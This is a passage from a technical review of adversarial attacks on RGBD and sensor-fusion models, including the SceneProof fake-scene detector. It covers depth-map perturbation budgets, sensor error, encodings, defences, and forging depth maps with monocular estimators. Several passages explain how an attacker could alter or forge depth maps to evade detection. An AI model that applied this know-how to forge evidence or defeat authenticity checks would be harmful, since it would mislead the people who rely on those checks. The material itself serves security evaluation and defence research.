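Altering the LiDAR map alone left the detector almost unable to find cars. The other two inputs still contained nearly all the information it needed, since a version trained without the LiDAR map scored 93.2. The detector failed because ordinary fusion has no rule for ignoring an input that disagrees with the rest, so features from the altered map outweigh the correct ones if they are strong enough. Yang and colleagues also computed the attack on a network that received only one input, and it still worked when transferred to the complete detector. An attacker can therefore succeed without seeing the other inputs or knowing how the model combines them.

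For cars, the attack on depth did more damage than the attack on colour, but with the household objects in the study by Zheng and colleagues, an attack on depth needed a larger budget than one on colour. The budget in the KITTI experiment was also generous. It allowed every pixel to change by up to a sixteenth of the full range (16/256), more than 15 times the change in the toy example. Whether that is small for a depth map depends on the distance the range covers.

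Wang and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with a different attack. They moved individual LiDAR points in space, within a limit set in metres, and built a depth map from the altered points. They tested their detectors on 202 frames from the Waymo driving dataset. Under attacks on the LiDAR points, the detectors that combined depth with the colour image kept much more of their accuracy than one that used depth alone. The combined detectors were also more accurate before the attack, with mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, against 0.238 for depth alone.

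The way the altered numbers reach the network may partly explain the difference from Yang and colleagues' result. Building a depth map from points means projecting them onto the image and filling the gaps between them, which smooths out some of the attack. AVOD, another detector in Wang and colleagues' tests, uses a top-down view of the points and preserves each displacement completely. It was much more vulnerable to attacks on the points than the detectors that used depth maps. An attacker who changes a finished depth map directly, as in SceneProof, avoids the smoothing.

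Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, studied a system that tracks the position of a moving RGBD camera while mapping its surroundings. When they altered only the depth images, the system consistently failed to estimate the camera's position, which they call catastrophic. When they instead altered the colour images, using changes computed on an unrelated image classifier, moderate changes made the system lose track in about 76% of the frames of one video, and the largest changes did so in 96% of the frames of a faster one.

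Depth errors can disrupt such systems even when nobody has chosen them to do harm. *F2G-Pose* (2026) tests a model that estimates the position and orientation of objects from RGBD images. Random depth noise, with a spread that grew with the square of the distance, did more damage than changes in exposure, white balance and illumination. This is consistent with the toy example, in which random noise was almost harmless. A classifier only has to keep its score on the right side of a boundary, while a pose estimator has to return distances and angles, so depth errors can directly affect its answer. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) also tests missing and noisy sensors, for models that label every pixel, but this provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

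Face-liveness models resemble SceneProof most closely, because they decide whether a camera is looking at a real face or a substitute such as a print or a screen. *AdvFAS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests CMFL, a liveness model that uses both colour and depth. White-box attacks on it succeeded almost every time. The result can't count as a depth-only one, but it shows that adding a depth input does not by itself protect a liveness check. *AdvFAS* covers only attacks that make a substitute pass as a live face, because the reverse poses little threat to face recognition. The near-total success therefore came in the direction that had been harder against SceneProof.

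## How large a change to a depth map is small

Attacks on colour images often allow each value to change by 1/255 of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that digital images often use 8 bits per value, which discards any difference below 1/255, and that a classifier should not respond to a change too small for the file to record. Depth values are distances, so the size of this change depends on the range they cover. Over 10 m, it is 3.9 cm. But Kinect depth maps may come as 16-bit files in steps of 1 mm, the format that *Calibration of Kinect for Xbox One* describes. If the attacker's software scales by the largest depth such a file can hold, about 65.5 m, then 1/255 is 25.7 cm. The change of 16/256 that Yang and colleagues allowed in their driving experiment would be 62.5 cm over a range of 10 m and 5 m over a range of 80 m.

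Colour budgets are also meant to keep people from noticing the change. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) tested this by asking 28 people whether the two images in a pair were the same. Of 40 pairs, 20 contained an image altered by up to 0.02 of the range, and on average people spotted one of the 20. The same test is hard to run on depth maps because people see a rendering of the distances, and the rendering affects what they notice. In an 8-bit grey picture covering 10 m, a change of 3.9 cm is one shade of grey, but in a shaded 3D view it can look like a surface covered in spikes. SceneProof does not require anyone to look at the depth map.

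### The sensor's own error

A more useful comparison is with the sensor's own error. A structured-light camera computes depth as z = f · b / m, from the focal length f, the baseline b between projector and camera, and the pattern's shift m, also called disparity. Differentiating with respect to m, and then replacing m by f · b / z, gives the depth error dz that results from a disparity error dm:

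dz = z² / (f · b) · dm.

The depth error grows with the square of the distance. In *Technical description of Kinect calibration*, Konolige and Mihelich worked out the figures for the first Kinect by calibrating several devices and examining their output. The infrared camera has a focal length of about 580 pixels, the baseline is about 7.5 cm, and the device reports disparity in steps of 1/8 pixel. At a distance of z metres, adjacent depth readings are therefore about 0.0029 · z² metres apart.

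| Distance | Gap between adjacent readings | 3.9 cm in sensor steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.9 mm | 14 |
| 2 m | 11.5 mm | 3.4 |
| 3 m | 26 mm | 1.5 |
| 4 m | 46 mm | 0.85 |
| 5 m | 72 mm | 0.55 |

In *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012) calibrated a Kinect against tape measurements at eight distances and got almost the same result, a depth step of 2.85 mm at 1 m. They also recorded a flat door from 0.5 m to 5 m away and fitted a plane to the readings at each distance. The scatter around the plane grew from a few millimetres to about 4 cm, which is consistent with a random error of half a step. At 5 m the door appeared as several parallel layers about 7 cm apart.

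A fixed budget of 3.9 cm is large for a cup at 1 m, where it equals about 13 sensor steps, but it is less than one step for a wall at 4 m. A budget of one sensor step per pixel would instead allow depth changes of 3 mm on the cup and 46 mm on the wall.

The square law does not hold for every sensor. In *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect*, Tölgyessy, Dekan and colleagues (2021) tested a time-of-flight camera and found a standard deviation of at most 17 mm and a distance error below 11 mm out to 3.5 m. Less reflective materials gave noisier readings, and the reported distance rose by 2 mm as the device warmed up. For the industrial structured-light camera in *Improving 3D Reconstruction Through RGB-D Sensor Noise Modeling* (2025), depth noise increased with the angle of the surface, and the outline of a flat target became unreliable when the target turned 70 to 80 degrees away. A budget based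 on sensor error therefore requires knowing the camera model, and ideally the material and slope at each pixel.

### What the encoding does to a change

Encoding a depth map can erase a change as well as magnify it. In *Recurrent Convolutional Fusion for RGB-D Object Recognition*, Loghmani, Planamente and colleagues (2018) chose to encode depth as surface normals, the directions that surfaces face, for the object recogniser RCFusion. Zheng and colleagues later attacked RCFusion and limited how much the encoded image could change.

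Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and colleagues, in *Depth Value Pre-Processing for Accurate Transfer Learning based RGB-D Object Recognition*, give a complete recipe. The program fills the holes in the depth map, smooths it, and estimates how fast the depth z changes in the horizontal direction x and the vertical direction y. The normal is

n = (−∂z/∂x, −∂z/∂y, 1),

scaled to length one. Each component then lies between −1 and 1, and the program converts it to a whole number from 0 to 255 and stores the three numbers as a colour.

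This formula uses only the differences in depth between nearby pixels. If an attacker adds 3.9 cm to every depth value, those differences stay the same and the encoded image hardly changes. It may change slightly because each pixel covers a little more of a surface that is farther away. In a program that accounts for this, a surface 2 m away that slopes at 45 degrees would appear to turn by about half a degree.

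An attacker could instead move alternate pixels 3.9 cm forward and 3.9 cm back. On a flat wall 2 m away, neighbouring pixels show points 3.4 mm apart, and their depths would now differ by 7.8 cm, so the computed normals would tilt by about 87 degrees. The largest change at any pixel is still 3.9 cm, as in the uniform shift.

The tilt also depends on how the program estimates the slope. A central difference compares the pixels on either side of the current one. In the alternating pattern, those two pixels have moved by the same amount, so the tilt disappears. An attacker who knows this can move two pixels forward and the next two back, which tilts the normals by about 85 degrees.

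Other encodings are sensitive to different changes. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition* scales depth to the range 0 to 255 and colours it from red for near to blue for far. If the scaling uses the nearest and farthest values in each image, adding the same distance to every pixel does not change the encoded image, but changing a single pixel can alter all of it. In a room with depths from 1 m to 4 m, changing one pixel to 10 m lowers the scaled value of the far wall from 255 to 85.

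*Learning Rich Features from RGB-D Images for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2014) introduced the HHA encoding, which uses disparity in one of its channels. Disparity is proportional to 1/z, so a 3.9 cm change affects that channel about 16 times as much at 1 m as at 4 m. The precision of a structured-light sensor falls with distance at closely the same rate, so a budget set in disparity would allow the same number of sensor steps at every distance.

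### Rounding, filters and holes

Attacks usually compute their changes as real numbers, but image files store whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) analysed 35 ways of making adversarial examples and found that almost all ignore the rounding, so an altered image may stop fooling the classifier once it is saved. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* addresses this by searching the allowed whole values, changing one pixel at a time. For depth maps, the effect of rounding depends largely on the file format. A 16-bit file in millimetres removes only changes below half a millimetre, while an 8-bit file covering 10 m removes changes below about 2 cm.

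The first Kinect also restricts depth values to a coarser grid, because its raw output has only 1,024 disparity levels. A value between two levels cannot have come straight from the sensor, so a defender could look for such values as a sign of tampering. But an attacker can round to the nearest level, and ordinary processing, such as smoothing, also produces values between levels.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) defends ordinary image classifiers by rounding and smoothing their inputs, on the theory that less detail gives an attacker fewer options. Coarse rounding is a poor fit for depth maps because steps of 3.9 cm would discard most of the sensor's precision at close range. Smoothing is a better fit, and a Kinect already does some. According to Konolige and Mihelich, the Kinect matches its projected pattern over a window of about 9 by 9 pixels, which blurs the depth map before any other software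 handles it. The recipe of Aakerberg and colleagues adds a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar depth and preserves sharp edges. The alternating pattern averages out if the filter treats depths 7.8 cm apart as similar. Otherwise the filter preserves the pattern as edges, and a later sharpening step may strengthen it.

Smoothing can also damage genuine data. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) tried a median filter on colour images containing patches that mislead depth-estimation software. The filter considerably weakened the attack but also distorted the depth estimates for untouched images. SceneProof's classifier also seems to have been sensitive to lost detail. It labelled as fake 75.2% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues had shrunk and re-enlarged, but only 36.4% of those they had heavily compressed.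 A defender who added a resampling step without retraining the classifier would probably reject many genuine photographs.

A broad, gentle change is much harder to filter out. For example, an attacker could add a 1 cm high bump to a wall 2 m away, with sides that rise evenly over 25 pixels, or about 9 cm. The bump's height is less than one sensor step, but its sides tilt by almost 7 degrees, which changes one channel of the normal image by about 15 of its 255 levels.

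An attacker can also disguise a change as a hole in the depth map. Deleting a reading at 2 m changes the stored number by the full 2 m, but the result looks like a common sensor fault. An attacker could easily make believable holes with the method in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition*, which takes 33,000 patches from Kinect recordings and combines their gaps into 50,000 masks to prepare a recogniser for damaged depth maps.

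Filling the holes in a depth map can spread a change into the filled pixels. Aakerberg and colleagues replace each missing value with the median of the valid values in the surrounding 5 by 5 square, and repeat this until no holes remain. At the rim of a large hole, few of those 25 values are valid, so an attacker who alters a few of the valid ones may control much of what the program fills in.

However, some holes have to stay empty. Konolige and Mihelich found a blank band eight pixels wide at the right edge of the Kinect's raw disparity image, where the matching window runs out of data. The Azure Kinect fills only a hexagon or a circle within its rectangular image. A distance stored in any of these blank regions would show that the map is not raw sensor output.

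Clipping removes some changes. If the program cuts off distances at 10 m, moving a wall from 11 m to 12 m has no effect.

The most extreme edit deletes every reading, leaving a depth map of only zeros. The undefended SceneProof classifier accepted 23.5% of the pairs with such maps. A simple check for missing data would catch all of these pairs.

### Measuring stealth

Lu and colleagues require that an attack create no visual artifacts, but this doesn't specify what counts as an artifact in a depth map. That depends partly on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants Alice's genuine pair rejected must keep the change small enough that her depth map still fits the photograph. A forger starts from a depth map that is already wrong, and Bob has no original to compare it with, so the altered map only has to look like something a camera could have recorded.

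The table below compares four changes to a Kinect depth map that shows a wall at 2 m and the front of a wardrobe at 1.4 m.

| Change | Largest change in depth | In sensor steps | Smoothness | Edges compared with the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything 3.9 cm farther away | 3.9 cm | About 3 on the wall, 7 on the wardrobe | Same as before | Still match |
| Alternate pixels 3.9 cm forward and back | 3.9 cm | About 3 on the wall, 7 on the wardrobe | Very rough | New edges everywhere |
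| Gentle bump on the wall | 1 cm | 0.9 | Almost the same | Still match |
| Whole map one pixel sideways | 60 cm | About 75 | Same as before | One pixel out of place |

Norms in metres are easy to calculate, but under L-infinity the first two changes are equal and the sideways move is by far the largest. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the same objection for ordinary images, where a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in the usual norms. The objection is stronger for depth because real cameras misalign their images too. Konolige and Mihelich typically found a rotation of about half a degree between the Kinect's two cameras. If software does not correct for it, this rotation displaces points at a distance of 1.5 m by about 1 cm, which is three or four pixels.

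Dividing each change by the sensor error accounts for distance. *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (2019) uses a simpler measure, which expresses tampering as a fraction of the mean depth at each pixel. A constant fraction does not follow the sensor's error, because 1% of the depth is more than three Kinect steps at 1 m but less than one at 4 m. The paper also records the smallest and largest depth that a fixed camera has measured at each pixel, as a reference for spotting unusual values. Alice has no such record because her camera moves.

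A change smaller than the sensor noise at every pixel can still be effective if the attacker chooses its directions, as in the toy attack. Limiting the change relative to sensor noise therefore limits how suspicious any one value looks, but does little to limit the effect on the classifier.

A smoothness test compares neighbouring depths or normals with those in genuine maps. It would easily detect the alternating pattern, in which neighbouring depths on the wall differ by about seven sensor steps, but not the bump. It would also have to allow for houseplants and the ragged outlines that Kinects give to foreground objects.

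Agreement between depth edges and colour edges comes closest to what SceneProof is supposed to check. *Learning Rich Features from RGB-D Images for Object Detection and Segmentation* notes that edges in two of the HHA channels often follow object boundaries, much as colour edges do. A test could count depth edges that have no counterpart in the photograph. It should not count colour edges that have no counterpart in the depth map, since posters and shadows create colour edges on flat surfaces. The test would still flag a white cupboard against a white wall, because the cupboard's depth edges would barely show in the photograph.

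These measures detect different changes, so a good experiment would report the budget in both metres and sensor steps, and compare the altered maps' smoothness and edges with those of genuine maps from the same camera. Without a stated budget for the SceneProof attacks, readers cannot tell whether the altered maps could have passed for Kinect recordings.

### Real surfaces and edited files

Zheng and colleagues left depth out of their physical attacks because an attacker would have to build objects to change it, whereas a printed sticker is enough to change colour. Depth is usually harder to change, but some changes need no elaborate construction, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it could occur in a real scene.

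Multiplying every distance by 1.5 moves a wall from 4 m to 6 m. The new map describes a room in which everything is 1.5 times as large, which would look the same in a photograph taken from the same viewpoint. The shapes still match, so a check has to rely on familiar sizes, such as a door that would now be 3 m high. The 1 cm bump could also be real, as a patch of uneven plaster, though such a patch might change the shading in the colour image.

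The alternating pattern, by contrast, would need pits about 3.5 mm wide and 7.8 cm deep in a wall 2 m away. A Kinect could not record such a wall properly, so for this camera the pattern can exist only in an edited file. The projector sits 7.5 cm to one side of the camera, so the raised parts would shade about 3 mm of each pit's width, and the matching window would blur together what remained.

Cameras can also record distances where there is no surface, as with flying pixels. An attacker can exploit such faults by choosing materials, without building any particular shape. Tölgyessy and colleagues found that fuzzy, porous or partly transparent materials changed the distances reported by the Azure Kinect. Projected patterns can make a sensor report a false surface, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that marking the cover of one lens shifted the depth from a commercial stereo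 camera. The camera itself then produces the false distances, so a check for values that the sensor could not have produced may miss them.

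## Attacks on colour, on depth and on both

An attacker who can edit the stored files can change the colours, the depth values or both, and the easiest choice depends on which channel the classifier is more sensitive to. Zheng and colleagues made the fullest comparison on RGBD images by attacking one model in all three ways. That model identifies objects and does not detect whether a scene is real, so the results apply only indirectly to SceneProof.

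### Colour and depth in an object recogniser

The model, RCFusion, has one 18-layer ResNet for colour and another for depth encoded as surface normals. Both start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs. A recurrent network combines their features into 100 numbers that describe the object, and a final layer uses them to pick the class.

Zheng and colleagues used two datasets. The RGB-D Object Dataset shows 300 household objects in 51 categories, filmed from several sides with a Kinect-style camera. Zheng and colleagues kept every fifth frame, which gave 41,877 images, and held out one object per category for testing, repeating this for ten splits. The Object Clutter Indoor Dataset (OCID) shows crowded scenes. They trained on 3,180 images of scenes with up to 20 objects and tested on 2,499 images of scenes with up to 10.

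| Model | Input | RGB-D Object | OCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCFusion | Colour and depth | 95.04% | 91.51% |
| RCFusion | Colour only | 88.70% | 87.02% |
| RCFusion | Depth only | 82.03% | 40.35% |
| Single ResNet-18 | Colour only | 87.65% | 88.08% |
| Single ResNet-18 | Depth only | 80.14% | 35.05% |

A classifier that uses depth alone does badly on OCID because many objects in OCID differ in colour but hardly in shape. A ball and an orange look much the same in a depth map, as do a tissue box and a cereal box.

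Zheng and colleagues attacked RCFusion with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, using L-infinity budgets of up to 2.5. Changing both channels reduced accuracy to zero at a small budget, and changing colour alone had about the same effect. Changing depth alone also reduced accuracy to zero, but at a larger budget. An intact colour image therefore does not protect RCFusion when the depth input is wrong, even though colour alone is enough for almost 90% accuracy.

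The near tie between colour alone and both channels is what one would expect if depth is the less sensitive channel. In the linear approximation, the budget needed to reverse a label is the distance to the decision boundary divided by the sum of the absolute gradient values. The sums for colour and depth add up when the attacker changes both, so the three budgets satisfy

1/ε_both = 1/ε_colour + 1/ε_depth.

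If an attack on depth alone needs four times the budget of an attack on colour alone, an attack on both still needs 80% of the colour-only budget, and the saving would be hard to see on a graph.

Zheng and colleagues also tested patches, which change only a square region of the colour image, as a printed sticker would. They computed a separate patch for each test image, which is the worst case for the defender, and increased its width to 112 pixels, enough to cover a quarter of the 224 by 224 input. The unaltered depth map gave RCFusion little protection. The model was only slightly more accurate under these attacks than a ResNet-18 that used colour alone, and its lead shrank as the patches grew.

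### An explanation from the hidden layers

Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause inside the two streams. They conjectured that a network whose layers all represent the data in much the same way has learned a simple function, with few holes where adversarial examples lie. They measured the similarity between layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Suppose n images pass through a network. The outputs of one layer form a matrix X with a row for each image, and the outputs of another layer form a matrix Z. For each layer, the method first computes how similar every pair of images is, which gives two n by n matrices, K_X and K_Z. In the simplest version, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their rows. The next step compares the two matrices:

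HSIC(X, Z) = tr(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)².

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It is large when the same pairs of images are close together in both layers. A final division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

CKA(X, Z) = HSIC(X, Z) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Z, Z)).

An invented example has four inputs: a red cap, a blue cap, a red plate and a blue plate. One layer has a single output with the values 1, 1, −1, −1, which separates caps from plates. Another layer gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which separates red from blue. The CKA between these two layers is 0. A third layer that adds their outputs gives 2, 0, 0, −2, and has a CKA of 0.5 with each of the first two.

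Zheng and colleagues compared every pair of layers within each stream. In the depth stream, they found large blocks of layers that were nearly alike. The colour stream showed less of this. The result held for both datasets and both similarity measures. They suggest that a depth map contains less to learn, so the layers of the depth network are redundant and its function is smoother. An attacker would then need a larger change to get the same effect.

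This may be right, but the evidence is a correlation across two kinds of input and two datasets. CKA also does not measure how fast a network's output changes with its input, and it ignores the overall size of a layer's outputs. Multiplying all the colour features by 100 just before they joined the depth features would leave the CKA values within each stream unchanged but give colour far more influence on the label. The measurements therefore can't distinguish a smoother depth stream from one that has less influence on the label.

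### Less reliance on depth

RCFusion may well rely less on depth than on colour. On OCID, a version without depth is 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the full model, and a version without colour is 51 points less accurate. On the RGB-D Object Dataset, the losses are 6 and 13 points. If reliance explained the whole difference between depth and colour attacks, depth-only attacks should need a much larger budget relative to colour attacks on OCID than on the RGB-D Object Dataset. Zheng and colleagues describe the same general pattern for both datasets but give no figures for the gap.

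Another test is to remove colour and see whether the distance channel is still hard to attack. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on cameras and LiDAR in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. They designed an object to sit on the roof of a car and simulated how it would appear to both sensors. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset. To attack one sensor, they optimised the object against only that sensor's branch of the detector, though the object still appeared in the data of both. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the car or reported an object that did not exist.

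| Detector | Object optimised against | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Nothing (random object) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

An object optimised for LiDAR did little better than a random one against the combined detector on KITTI, but the success rate was more than three times as high against a detector that used only LiDAR. LiDAR data are therefore not hard to attack in themselves, and the camera seems to have protected the combined detector. This supports the reliance explanation, although the LiDAR-only figures come from a different detector, and the object had to fit within a small box, which limited its shape more than its colours.

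Low reliance on depth cannot fully explain RCFusion's lower sensitivity to depth changes either, because such changes brought its accuracy to zero. Zheng and colleagues' data do not show how much of the lower sensitivity comes from smoothness and how much from the weight the model gives to depth.

### What the budget measures

Another problem with the comparison is that the depth budget applies to the image of surface normals, not to distances. Zheng and colleagues do not state the budget's unit. They describe subtracting average values in preprocessing but mention no rescaling, so the scale probably runs from 0 to 255. The largest budget, 2.5, would then be about 1% of the range.

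On that scale, 2.5 levels correspond to a tilt of about 1.1 degrees for a surface that faces the camera. On a wall 2 m away, this tilt changes the depth by only 0.07 mm between neighbouring pixels. A file that stores depth in whole millimetres could approximate it with a 1 mm step every 15 pixels. The first Kinect's depth step at that distance is 11.5 mm, so an attack that looks large in the encoded picture may change the depth very little.

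But the encoded picture also gives the attacker more freedom than a depth map would. Projected gradient descent can separately change the three numbers at each pixel, whereas a depth map has only one number per pixel. The slopes of a depth map must also be consistent, because the rises and falls along any closed path must cancel. Most altered pictures of normals therefore correspond to no depth map, and an attacker who can edit only distances could not produce them.

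These two effects work in opposite directions, so the ranking of colour and depth might change if the budget were measured in metres or sensor steps. This could be tested directly by including the encoding in the gradient calculation and searching over the depth values themselves.

### Rejecting inputs far from their class

Giving up colour would remove the more sensitive channel, but 40.35% accuracy on OCID rules that out. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept both channels and added a detector. It uses the 100 numbers, R(x), that RCFusion computes for each input x. For each class γ, they averaged these numbers over the n_γ training images of the class to get its centroid:

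C_γ = (1/n_γ) · Σ R(x_k).

A new input receives a class from RCFusion as usual. The detector then measures the distance to the centroid of that class,

E(x) = ‖R(x) − C_γ‖₂,

and rejects the input if E(x) is greater than a threshold β. To set the threshold, they raised β in tiny steps until the detector rejected no more than 10% of the unaltered training images. This requires only one pass through the training data and no adversarial examples. If SceneProof used the same setting, Alice would have to expect about one rejection in ten genuine pairs from the detector alone.

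Zheng and colleagues tested the detector with an adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the centroids and the threshold, and tries to produce a wrong class without a rejection. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so they replaced it during the attack with the smooth function

1 / (1 + exp(−30 · (E(x) − β))).

When the attacker could change the whole image, the defended model's accuracy still fell to zero as the budget grew, but more slowly than plain RCFusion's. The detector helped less on a single ResNet-18, where the only notable gain was for depth images from the RGB-D Object Dataset. The defended model lost accuracy more slowly when AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers, replaced ResNet-18 inside RCFusion, but that version's accuracy on the RGB-D Object Dataset was only 83.72% even without an attack or detector.

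The scoring favours the detector. Rejecting a correctly classified image counts as an error if the image is unaltered, but every rejection counts as a success once an attack begins. Images that the detector would have rejected anyway therefore turn from errors into successes at the smallest possible attack budget.

This probably explains an odd result with patches, in which the defended model was more accurate under small patches than under none. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to slightly altered images landing in regions far from the training data, where the detector rejects them. But an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a strong attack should never do worse than no attack under the same scoring. The rise must come from the change in scoring, from weakness in the attack, or from both. The attack's objective may contribute, because the scores of all the object classes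 shrink together as an input nears rejection, so the search can at first appear to make progress by getting the input rejected.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the detector with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. They trained one version of RCFusion with a fixed budget for each dataset, 0.1 or 0.2, and another with budgets drawn at random from nine values between 0.1 and 2.5. Both versions were only slightly more robust than the undefended model, and the detector did better. However, rejecting an input could count as a success only for the detector. A fairer comparison would let the adversarially trained model reject the 10% of inputs it is least certain about as well. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two defences could also be combined.

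### Other pairs of sensors

Colour is not always much weaker than the other channel. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal infrared image. The dataset has 1,569 such pairs, about half of them taken at night. Both inputs are ordinary images with values from 0 to 255, so equal budgets are easier to compare than in RCFusion. The table gives the share of its original score that the network kept. The score measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

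| Attack and budget | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method, 10 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 33.7% |
| One-step sign method, 20 | 38.1% | 38.9% | 30.0% |
| One-step sign method, 40 | 35.0% | 34.2% | 28.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 | 36.9% | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 | 28.6% | 33.2% | 27.3% |

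The colour and depth channels were about equally vulnerable. Under projected gradient descent, attacking both with a budget of 10 did about as much damage as attacking one with a budget of 20, as the linear rule predicts for two equally sensitive channels. At a budget of 10, however, the one-step method did more damage than projected gradient descent, which should be the stronger attack. Yu and colleagues may not have run projected gradient descent long enough, so small differences in the table mean little.

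Studies of cameras and LiDAR disagree on which is more vulnerable to attack. Tu and colleagues found that the camera was, but in the earlier KITTI experiment with altered depth maps, changing the LiDAR map harmed car detection most. The attackers in the KITTI experiment could change every pixel of the map separately, while Tu and colleagues had to find one solid object that would return plausible LiDAR points.

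Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a driving simulator to attack DAL, a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR. They put printed patches on vehicles and pedestrians to mislead the cameras, and attached specially shaped objects to mislead the LiDAR. With the patches alone, mean average precision was 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Patches and objects together reduced both figures to zero. A camera attack reduced a camera-only detector's precision to zero, so LiDAR apparently gave DAL some protection when the LiDAR itself was not attacked. The results do not include DAL's precision without an attack or under a LiDAR attack alone, so they can't show which sensor was weaker.

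*Agent-OBJ* (2026) is also designed to mislead both sensors with a single object. It uses text prompts to generate the object's shape and appearance, and is a black-box attack because it needs only the detectors' confidence scores to guide the search. The objects transfer between camera-only and combined detectors.

The clearest support for the reliance explanation comes from work on cameras and radar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models with eight ways of degrading the camera image and three ways of corrupting the radar data. For one model that estimates distances, strong blur increased the average error to about five times its original value, while radar distances that were wrong by 200% increased it by only 13%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models depend mainly on the dense camera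 image, discard radar points that do not fit it, and give doubtful ones less weight. The comparison is rough because the changes were not optimised against the models, and blur and radar error have no common scale.

Which channel is weaker also depends on the task. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed one sensor's data without changing any values. Late LiDAR data harmed object detection most, while late camera images harmed object tracking most.

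Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* that RGBD grasping models may be more sensitive to depth than to colour, because the right grip depends on shape. They add adversarial patterns to the image of a human hand to protect it, so that the robot reaches for objects elsewhere. To balance the channels, they divide the length of the depth gradient by a third of the length of the colour gradient. This ratio would be about 1.73 even if depth and each colour channel were equally sensitive, because the combined gradient of three equally strong colour channels is only √3 times as long as the gradient of one. The reported ratios of 0.99 to 1.03 were measured after a correction meant to bring them close to 1, so they do not show how large the original imbalance was.

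The most effective perturbation can also look different in each channel. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) attacks systems that recognise the same person across cameras. Its perturbations partly followed the person's appearance in colour images, but consisted mainly of texture in near-infrared and thermal images. An attack that works well on colour may therefore be a poor model for an attack on depth, and if an attack on depth has little effect, this could be partly because the method was developed for photographs.

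### When the label depends on a match

Depth should matter more for a classifier that checks whether colour and depth agree than it did for RCFusion. This is an inference, because none of these studies compares attacks on colour and depth for such a classifier.

An object recogniser can rely mostly on colour, but a classifier that tests whether a photograph and a depth map match can't, because the same photograph can form a real pair with one depth map and a fake pair with another. If every photograph and every depth map in a dataset appeared once in a real pair and once in a fake one, a classifier given only colour could do no better than guess. An accurate classifier would therefore have to use depth as more than a minor addition to colour.

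SceneProof's training data were less balanced, which may have further increased the influence of depth. In 38% of the training fakes, a network had predicted the depth map from a genuine photograph. The colour image alone cannot show that such a pair is fake, but the depth map might, for instance because it lacks the holes usual in Kinect depth maps. Training would then make the classifier rely more on depth, whereas OCID made RCFusion rely more on colour.

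The smoothness that Zheng and colleagues found in the depth stream may not carry over to a network that detects when a depth map is slightly out of place. Such a network has to respond to the exact position of edges, which could make it more sensitive to small changes in depth than a network that needs only a rough shape to tell a ball from a box.

To check this, someone would have to attack SceneProof's classifier through colour, depth and both, with the depth budget measured in sensor steps. Colour might still be the more sensitive channel, since a forger can also reduce a mismatch by changing the photograph. But Bob is supposed to look at the photograph and believe it, so any visible change could make him suspicious. He may never look at the depth map, so a forger might reasonably attack depth even if it needed a larger budget.

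## Forging a whole depth map

A forger can compute a new depth map with software that estimates depth from a single photograph, instead of slightly altering another room's map. Lu and colleagues expected forgery to be hard because depth maps are difficult to edit convincingly and the edits must also fit the colour image. Depth-estimation software largely removes the second difficulty. If a forger pastes a piano into a bedroom photograph and runs the software on the result, the depth map will usually contain a piano in the same place.

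### Estimating depth from one picture

A photograph alone does not determine distance. An object of width W at a distance d spans

w = f · W / d

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 500, a door 0.8 m wide spans 200 pixels from 2 m away, and so does a doll's-house door 8 cm wide from 20 cm away. An estimator therefore has to rely on the usual sizes and shapes of things in its training data.

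The predicted depth maps among SceneProof's fakes came from a network that Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) described in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*. Early estimators worked only on the kind of scene they were trained on. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a model trained on the rooms of NYU Depth v2 would fail on street scenes, and vice versa. Newer models are trained on much larger and more varied datasets and work far better on unfamiliar images.

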